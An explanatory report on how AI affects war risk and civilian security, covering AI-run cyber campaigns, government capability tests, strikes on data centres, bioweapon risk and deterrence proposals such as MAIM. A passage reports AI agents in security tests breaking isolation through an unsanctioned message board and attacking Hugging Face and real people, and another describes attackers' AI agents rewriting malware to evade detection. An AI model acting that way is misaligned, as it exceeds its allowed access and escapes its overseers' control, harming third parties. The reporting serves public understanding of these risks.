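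Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 22 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030, according to the LessWrong post on timelines. The post says the first figure might be a bit high. Together, these figures imply that if China has not invaded by the end of 2027, the chance that it will do so in 2028 or 2029 is (37 − 22) / (100 − 22), or 19 per cent.

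These odds are high compared with the historical record. If the United States had an even chance of joining the war, the odds would imply about an 18 per cent chance of war between America and China before 2030. Estimates based on the years without a great-power war since 1945 put the chance of one at between 6 and 21 per cent for a whole decade. Taiwan is the most likely cause of such a war, so some increase over the average is reasonable. But play-money traders have little reason to correct a dramatic overestimate, and the war games give Chinese leaders strong reasons for caution.

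China is more likely to use some lesser form of force against Taiwan than to invade. It already sends ships and aircraft around the island every day and regularly holds large exercises there. It could start inspecting cargo ships with little warning and stop if the response was stronger than it expected, whereas an invasion would be much harder to call off.

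## How AI could bring attacks to people far from any front

Even in a war over Taiwan, most Americans would be thousands of kilometres from the fighting. Distance has long protected them because an enemy needed ships, aircraft or missiles to do serious damage in Ohio. Few countries could afford such a force, and the US government could identify the attacker and retaliate.

Only 19 hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks. But American investigators identified al-Qaeda as responsible within days, and within three months the United States had driven the Taliban, who had sheltered the group, from power. A small force is less of a threat if the victim can find and punish those responsible. Newer means of attack make this harder, to different degrees.

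| Means of attack | Needs a large force? | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Can the victim punish the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by a state | No | Often, but slowly | Yes, if it is sure enough |
| Cyberattack by criminals | No | Sometimes | Only if a government will arrest them |
| Biological attack by a small group | No | Perhaps not for years | Yes, but the threat may not deter fanatics |
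| Small drone launched nearby | No | Often not | Yes, if police catch the pilot |
| Missiles or long-range drones fired by a state | A smaller one than before | Usually | Yes |
| AI agents acting without orders | No | Yes, if their operator keeps records | It can punish the operator, who intended no attack |

In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that threats of retaliation work poorly against attacks that can stay covert, such as hacking and sabotage. He was writing about attacks on AI projects, but the same problem applies to attacks on power companies.

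### Chinese intruders in American utilities

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group showed little interest in the secrets spies usually want, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies involvement.

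Accounts differ on how well the group has done since then. Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency said that it had failed to keep its footholds, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. The security firm Dragos considers the group still active and says that the hackers obtained data useful for planning attacks on electric and water utilities, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still active*. Both accounts could be right, because hackers who lose access to a water system's network can try other networks and can still use any plans they stole.

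Such groups also disguise their location by working through hijacked home and small-office devices, according to an advisory from the United States and its allies described in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). One such network infected more than 200,000 devices. The agencies still named China, but an investigation takes time, and a president would find it harder to retaliate after months of forensic work than after a missile strike.

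Volt Typhoon began its work before AI could have helped it much. AI could now let China attack many more utilities at once, or let weaker groups attempt the same thing.

### Campaigns in which AI did most of the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a few. MSSP Alert's *Google* reports that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attempt. If skilled labour had been the only limit, AI could have let the same team run five to ten times as many attacks.

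The method has since spread to other groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

One group, whose methods and targets pointed to Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until they went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to detect an attacker's tools, and this automation takes away much of that time.

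Suspected members of a criminal collective broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out a sophisticated attack, which also makes it harder for investigators to tell whether a government or a gang was responsible.

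Anthropic can see only what people do with its own models, and it chose the most notable cases. The attackers mostly stole information and did not try to shut anything down, though the criminals claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use, so the trend extends beyond Anthropic's customers.

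### What official tests have found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that an AI model can complete reliably. AISI first estimated that this length of time doubled every eight months, but by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The first rate means 2.8-fold growth in a year, and the second means almost sixfold. Two newer models then beat both trends and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly.

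AISI also builds practice networks, called ranges, on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. In the tests reported in May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in six of ten attempts and the attack on a second network in three of ten. No one was defending either network, and the model started with access to them.

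The newest result is more worrying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Safeguards are much less useful on models that anyone can download and alter. In 2025 these downloadable models trailed the best ones on hacking tasks by 6 to 10 months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. If they match the latest advances within ten months, then by autumn 2027 anyone could have a model able to beat Zero Energy. AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap do not predict whether they will catch up that quickly.

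Real attacks have started to increase too. The journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, all of them exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

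### An attack that no state ordered

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

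Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly using basic methods. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after some of its own agents took sustained action against real people, and resumed most testing around the start of October.

Hugging Face doesn't run hospitals or water systems, so the physical danger was small. But a threat of retaliation can't prevent an attack that nobody decided to make. Governments can give companies reasons to supervise their AI agents better, so preventing such attacks is more like preventing industrial accidents than deterring an enemy.

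### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran hit American computing infrastructure with conventional weapons in March 2026. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes drone or missile strikes on three Amazon data centres. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly and that a drone that landed nearby damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. Kahn writes that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war.

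An Iranian news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to reveal how the site supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some operations on Amazon's cloud, including Claude for some intelligence tasks. Nobody has established that the strikes interrupted any of those operations.

After fighting resumed in July, Iran claimed it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and the site had already been offline for months, so an outage could not confirm the claim. Iran had also threatened a planned $30 billion OpenAI-backed AI data centre in Abu Dhabi.

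The earlier strikes did lasting damage. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that its Bahrain region was still out of service (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had moved elsewhere by using backups or copying data they could still reach, but a business that had kept all its data in the damaged zone could not recover it.

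These sites were within easy reach of Iran, so the strikes are weak evidence about the safety of a data centre in Virginia. AI also mattered here mainly as a reason to attack. As armies use commercial data centres for intelligence and planning, their enemies have more reason to hit buildings that also serve shops and hospitals. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Fortune that local wars could spread if armies strike the distant command centres and data centres that control an enemy's drones.

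Civilians also depend on cables that pass through war zones. Seventeen undersea cables in the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Damage to them could slow communications for people with no connection to the fighting.

### Drones launched from nearby

A small drone can't cross an ocean, but someone can launch it from a car park near its target. Ukraine did this on a large scale when it attacked Russian bombers with drones launched from trucks. An attacker in the United States could buy a drone locally and wouldn't have to cross a border on the day of the attack.

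Airports such as Copenhagen's are easy to disrupt because they have to stop flights even for a drone that turns out to be harmless. Guards at many military bases prepared for intruders at the gate or enemy aircraft from abroad rather than drones. If police shot down a drone over a stadium, the wreckage could fall on the crowd.

AI guidance reduces the skill an attacker needs, as it has for Ukrainian soldiers. But a small drone carries little explosive, so it could kill people in a crowd but would cause far less destruction than a bombing raid. The more likely effect on people in rich countries is closed airports, cancelled events and expensive protection for places that never needed it before.

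### Fearon's forecast about small groups

James Fearon, who doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction and undermine whole societies with propaganda. He expects these to be AI's worst effects on security and considers them a greater concern than conquest by a country with AGI.

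Biological weapons worry him most. If AI let anyone design, make and release a deadly and highly infectious germ, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Suppose one person in 100 million wanted to, which makes 80 people. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.8 per cent. If AI raised each person's chance to one in 100, it would be

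1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show why a tiny number of would-be attackers is reassuring only while nearly all of them lack the ability to carry out an attack.

How much AI adds to that ability is hard to measure. A model may answer biology questions very well, yet a beginner who follows its answers can still fail in the laboratory. A good test would give harmless practical work to two similar groups of beginners, one with a model and one with only the internet. In a 2025 review cited by Fearon, Nicole Wheeler found that experts disagreed about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic germ. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity it disrupted in 2026. That is evidence that some people try to use models this way, but not that they could have made a weapon.

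Fearon thinks small groups may have failed so far because producing and delivering a dangerous agent on a large scale is difficult and easier for the authorities to notice. Contagious germs would make this easier because an attacker would not need to produce much. He is slightly less worried about governments, which have to fear retaliation and infection among their own people. He also expects more laboratory accidents.

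Fearon expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division, which would make it harder for people to act together, even against dangers from AI. He dismisses the idea of an AI that could persuade nearly everyone of whatever its owner wanted, and he admits that social media already has these divisive effects without much help from AI. Weisiger adds that people who suspect a message is AI propaganda may resist it more strongly. Nationalist resistance of that kind would protect a country from a foreign message, but the suspicion could also make people ignore a true warning from their own government.

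Fearon calls his forecast a guess, and he claims only that small groups are a greater threat than conquest. Americans were never very likely to face an invasion, so this doesn't show that terrorists are more dangerous than a war between the United States and China. Such a war could start by mistake and kill far more people than most terrorist attacks, although an engineered pandemic might kill a similar number.

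### Why large attacks may stay rare

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and wanted to kill on a huge scale. Its attempts to use biological agents in the 1990s killed nobody. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than it had hoped. Few groups have both the wish to commit mass murder and the patience to learn how, and many violent groups want a territory or a following that a pandemic would destroy.

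According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is also unlikely to change what attackers want, though it is very likely to make them faster and more efficient. A criminal who wants a ransom gains little by leaving a city without water for a month.

Cyberattacks have also done less than people feared. Weisiger observes that they have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reason to use its full abilities. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. An attack in December 2023 disrupted Ukraine's largest mobile network, which had about 24 million subscribers, but service recovered within days.

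This is strong evidence about attacks by skilled people, who can work on only so many targets at a time, but weaker evidence about AI agents that could attack hundreds of utilities at once. When one region loses power, crews from neighbouring regions can help, but they would have to stay at home if every region lost power. Utilities that have replaced hand-operated switches with computers would also recover more slowly than Ukraine did in 2015.

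Fearon suggests that hacking could even make war slightly less likely. A general who suspects that an enemy has broken into the army's computers can't be sure that a complicated attack will work. That doubt could restrain a government planning an invasion, but it wouldn't restrain a criminal gang.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain

AI can find software flaws as easily for people who want to exploit them as for people who want to fix them. Large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

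A fix protects only the computers that install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. If attackers need A days to exploit a published flaw and an organisation needs D days to install the fix, the organisation is exposed for

D − A days,

or not at all if D is smaller than A.

| Situation | Attackers need | Organisation needs | Time exposed |
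|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 days | 20 days | None |
| AI helps only the attackers | 1 day | 20 days | 19 days |
| AI also speeds up repair | 1 day | 12 hours | None |
| Old equipment with no available fix | 1 day | Years | Until someone replaces it |

The numbers are only examples, but they show how a country could find flaws faster than ever and still become less safe. After AISI's December result, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A large bank can probably do that, but a small water company may have one technician and pumps that it cannot switch off for every update.

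Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's computer, but a hospital can't let an agent change its systems without checking that the equipment still works, and somebody has to take responsibility if it doesn't. This disadvantage should shrink as automatic repair becomes more reliable, but it will probably last longest in the services people most need.

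Defenders also gain if they can use the best models before attackers get something similar. A six-month lead would let software companies find and fix many flaws before a free model could find them. The lead would help much less if customers took a year to install the fixes. New programs bring new flaws, so this work can never be finished.

When repair is too slow, operators can disconnect the equipment. In May 2026 the American government started the CI Fortify programme to help essential services run for long periods while cut off from outside networks, according to Aviatrix. Operators can isolate equipment without finding every flaw, but they need spare parts and staff who know how to run the system by hand.

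Defending against a new disease takes much longer than updating software. AI might help design a vaccine in days, but researchers would still have to test it and factories would have to make billions of doses while the disease spread. Governments can prepare factories to shorten that delay and stockpile protective equipment for use in the meantime. Both measures would also help against a natural pandemic.

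## What governments could do to prevent a war over AI

Preventing a war over AI is harder than installing software fixes or stockpiling masks, which a government can do regardless of what its rivals do. A rival's leaders could start a war by bombing, hacking or sabotaging the data centres of a country they fear is pulling ahead, so preventing one means convincing them that such an attack is a bad idea.

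Suppose an attack has a probability p of stopping an AI project, stopping it is worth G to the attacker, and the attacker expects to lose C through retaliation and other harm. Attacking makes sense if

pG > C.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the remedies by whether they make an attack fail, increase the attacker's losses or make the attack unnecessary. These lower p, raise C and lower G, respectively. If G is 10, p is 0.5 and C is 3, attacking is worthwhile because pG, which is 5, exceeds C. Halving p, doubling C or halving G would each be enough to prevent the attack.

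### Making an attack fail

Companies and governments can shoot down missiles, hide data centres, strengthen buildings and software, and spread the work over many sites, including some in allied countries. They have to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever they left unprotected. Protection also does little to deter attacks that cost almost nothing. If a hack's cost, C, is only 0.1 and success is worth 10, the hack is worth trying even with a one in twenty chance of success, because the expected gain is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

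*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The paper doesn't present this as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

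The Rideout strategy could also make the United States less likely to attack China, since a country that expects to hold its own against a rival with AGI can risk waiting. But nobody knows which weapons to prepare for, and private companies own most American data centres. Mueller expects these companies to resist spending on resilience unless someone convinces them they need it.

### Making an attack costly

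American and Chinese nuclear weapons already discourage a large missile attack on either country's data centres. Smaller attacks are harder to deter. A threat to damage the attacker's AI industry may not work, because a country that is losing the race might gladly accept that loss to inflict a larger one on the leader. A threat to do something worse is harder to believe. Leaders can make it more credible by announcing exactly what would trigger it, but then the opponent knows how far it can go without triggering a response.

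Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 6 on an attacker, but the attacker expects only a one in four chance of being identified, its expected loss is 1.5. Better methods of tracing hackers therefore strengthen deterrence, and Mueller sees no drawback to them, since they threaten only those planning an attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A more radical proposal, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), would use the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from building superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would see a rival's attempt as a threat to its survival, because success could leave it at the rival's mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls.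 The great power would therefore sabotage the project, and a rival that expected this would have reason not to start.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they want governments to make it more stable. The threat works only if AI projects stay easy to damage, so this calls for the opposite of Rideout's protection.

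Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has collected objections to MAIM from individual researchers at RAND, IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), along with the replies to them. The objections concern four conditions that MAIM depends on.

#### Seeing the project in time

Hendrycks and his co-authors think spying would be easy, because an unknown flaw in office messaging software or employees' iPhones would be enough to spy on most AI companies. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that each side would watch the other so nervously that they would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Delaney adds that spies can report what a project has built more easily than what it will lead to, and that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will become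 superintelligence.

Governments might also have little time to act. If AI research sped up tenfold, the three months a government took to notice and decide how to respond would bring as much progress as two and a half years did at the old pace.

Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose the strictest level of security at AI companies, because rivals need to see inside. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so companies would have to keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese spies. This is becoming harder as AI gives criminals some of the skills of a state.

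#### Agreeing on a line

The most natural red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones. Delaney objects that this could happen gradually. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and the United States could keep expanding AI's role in small steps, none of which would justify an attack.

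One reply is that unclear red lines can also deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired. The comparison has limits, because both sides can see a jet cross a border, whereas American engineers might hand over the last part of their research to AI without Chinese officials noticing, or without agreeing among themselves that they had done so.

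#### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. A project on this scale would cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could bribe workers or tamper with equipment during construction. The researchers expect cyberattacks to be enough to sabotage a project in most cases, partly because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide the sabotage.

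Mazarr's objection that there are too many AI sites to destroy without nuclear weapons would be stronger if developers trained one model across many places. Delaney mentions an easier option, in which China claims to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if this were a bluff, American generals might not dare to rely on the model. Delaney also considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could wreck electronics across much of the country. That would probably stop AI development for years, but it would be close to starting the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

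#### Keeping the response limited

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying and hidden sabotage, through open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, to attacks on other targets. They want both governments to understand the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a wider war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities. Mueller points out that a threat to retaliate is more believable if civilians live near the target, so measures that make sabotage less deadly may also make it more tempting.

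Companies and armies use many of the same data centres. If one failed during a crisis over Taiwan, American commanders might not know whether China had attacked an AI project or was blinding them before an invasion.

#### How likely is it to work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear standoff was fairly stable because neither superpower could gain by attacking first. MAIM depends on a readiness to attack first, and the longer a country waits, the closer its rival gets to a system that could block the attack.

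Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope fear of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections, which would make sabotage unnecessary. This is the best argument for MAIM, although it assumes that governments planning to sabotage each other's laboratories could also negotiate inspections.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will slow American AI development by at least six months. He puts the chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70 per cent. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will act, and then another 60 per cent that the United States will back down:

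0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The result is sensitive to each guess. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering them by ten gives 15 per cent. The calculation also counts only cases in which China carries out sabotage, so it leaves out the possibility that the threat alone works. A one in four chance is too low to rely on, but high enough that anyone planning an American superintelligence project should expect sabotage.

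### Making an attack unnecessary

Mueller recalls that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought not attacking would be even worse. A threat of punishment has little effect on a government in that position. Reassurance works by improving what the government can expect if it doesn't attack.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that neither would trust such a promise by itself, so he would support it with better intelligence about each other's progress, enough investment to keep either side from falling far behind, and above all more resilient societies. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would force a rival to act or submit.

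The plan depends on that forecast being right. If AI does improve itself very quickly, governments would find a promise not to attack hardest to keep when it mattered most. But the disaster recovery plans and cyberattack-resistant power grids Mazarr proposes would still be useful.

The remedies can also undermine each other. If a country protects its data centres well, a rival has less power to punish it for misbehaving and so is less reassured. Sharing technology can reduce suspicion but also improve the other side's ability to attack. Companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, but Mueller advises American officials not to, since a rival who believes such claims has more reason to fear losing the race.

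### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments could agree on nuclear inspections but would struggle to agree on AI inspections. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or its car industry. To find out whether an AI system was military, an inspector might need to see its code, its training data and how people used it. That could reveal military weaknesses and the trade secrets of a large part of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in the "dead zone" for arms control when its civilian and military uses look alike and checking which is which gives away too much.

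One proposed remedy is to make military AI look different from civilian AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. Later the armed forces put missiles in hardened underground silos in remote places, while the space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This let other countries tell them apart, although nobody had planned it for that purpose.

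Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to do this deliberately. Members might put a digital mark in every military AI system, run it on separate hardware and require it to show how it reached its decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from members. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology. Companies would join for fear of losing customers. Similarly, American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

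A mark identifies only the systems that a government admits to, so a country could hide a military system by leaving the mark off. Finding that system would require the intrusive inspections that Vaynman and Volpe are trying to avoid. The cartel proposal also barely addresses a superintelligence project at a civilian company. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. If leaders believed that AGI would let one country disarm the others, they would have a strong reason to cheat, so the cartel suits a world in which a war over AI is already unlikely.

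### What inspectors could and could not check

A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the building, its cooling equipment and often its power lines. A few companies make nearly all the best chips, so governments could also count the chips as they leave the factory and require hardware that reports their approximate location.

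| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Satellites, electricity records, visits | A country could split the work among smaller sites |
| The number of advanced chips | Factory records, location reports, spot checks | Smuggling and chips made at home |
| What a data centre is training | Inspection of code and logs | Reveals commercial and military secrets |
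| Research on better methods | Spying or informants | A few people can do it in an ordinary office |
| Copies of a finished model | No reliable method | A copy fits on a few disks |

A small error in counting a country's chips could miss enough of them for a large AI project. China has computing power equal to about 4.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, so a 2 per cent error could miss the equivalent of 88,000, nearly as many as the largest AI cluster of 2024 contained. More efficient AI methods would make such projects easier to hide. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

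Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to inspect data centres. A program that both countries trusted could examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the centre was keeping to the agreement. This might protect each country's secrets, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the program. They call the idea speculative, and it would still miss any data centre that inspectors didn't know about. Delaney thinks that people on both sides of the debate over MAIM should support research on verification, because without verification neither country could trust a pause.

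### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that, even without an agreement, talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

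Chinese and American officials held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held one earlier official meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024. At the Washington summit that followed the September session, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

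The two governments used different names for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides were negotiating about machines far more capable than people.

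According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

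If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a direct channel between the two governments would let American officials explain before Chinese officials assumed it was a deliberate attack. The channel would work only if Chinese officials answered and believed the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary.

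Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

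The most specific promises concern human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second agreement covers far more decisions, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets an hour is involved in every decision but may have too little time to judge each one.

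None of these agreements limits what either country may build. They could reduce the risk of a war that begins with a misunderstanding, but not the risk of a deliberate preventive war.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

The AI company heads who called for restraint in September 2026 revived the question of whether the United States could slow down without letting China overtake it. Suppose America leads by L months of progress at the present pace. If America slows to a fraction s of that pace and China moves at a fraction c, the lead lasts for

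L / (c − s) months,

provided that China is faster. With a six-month lead, America at half speed and China at full speed, China catches up in a year. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones. If they slowed to three quarters of their present pace because they had less to copy, the lead would last two years.

A country acting alone can therefore gain some time for safety work, but not much. If both countries slowed equally, the lead would not shrink, and neither would have to fear that its caution had helped the other. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want some of the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a good argument against a pause that relies on trust, but a weaker one against a limit on very large data centres, which inspectors could check reasonably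 well for as long as dangerous AI needs them.

### Would a secure American lead keep the peace?

Supporters of an American lead think it is the surest protection against war. If China were far behind, American companies could take longer to test new systems without giving China the advantage. China would have little hope of dominating others with AI, so the United States would have no reason to attack it. China might not attack either. The United States has led in AI for years without provoking an attack, and Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let Americans build AGI first, copy it and then put it to better use.

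The opposing argument, which Katzke and Futerman also make in *The Manhattan Trap*, is that a lead large enough to make Americans feel safe would make China feel defenceless. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a congressional commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They imagine a huge desert compound, easily visible to satellites, with Chinese citizens making up much of its staff because so many leading researchers are Chinese. They don't believe Beijing would wait for the project to succeed without responding.

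American leaders could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government. Delaney suggests strengthening the promise by building it into the AI, which would refuse to help with such a plan and block any attempt to create a version without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this constraint. There is also a commitment problem, because Chinese officials would have to believe that the rule would survive once nobody could force the United States to keep it.

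China has little reason to risk nuclear war over an American lead of a few months, but it has a strong reason to stop a lead that might let the United States disarm it. The safest course for the United States is therefore probably to stay modestly ahead, avoid a crash programme aimed at dominance, and let China see enough to verify this. This would become much harder if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a modest lead could then become decisive even if the US government never sought that.
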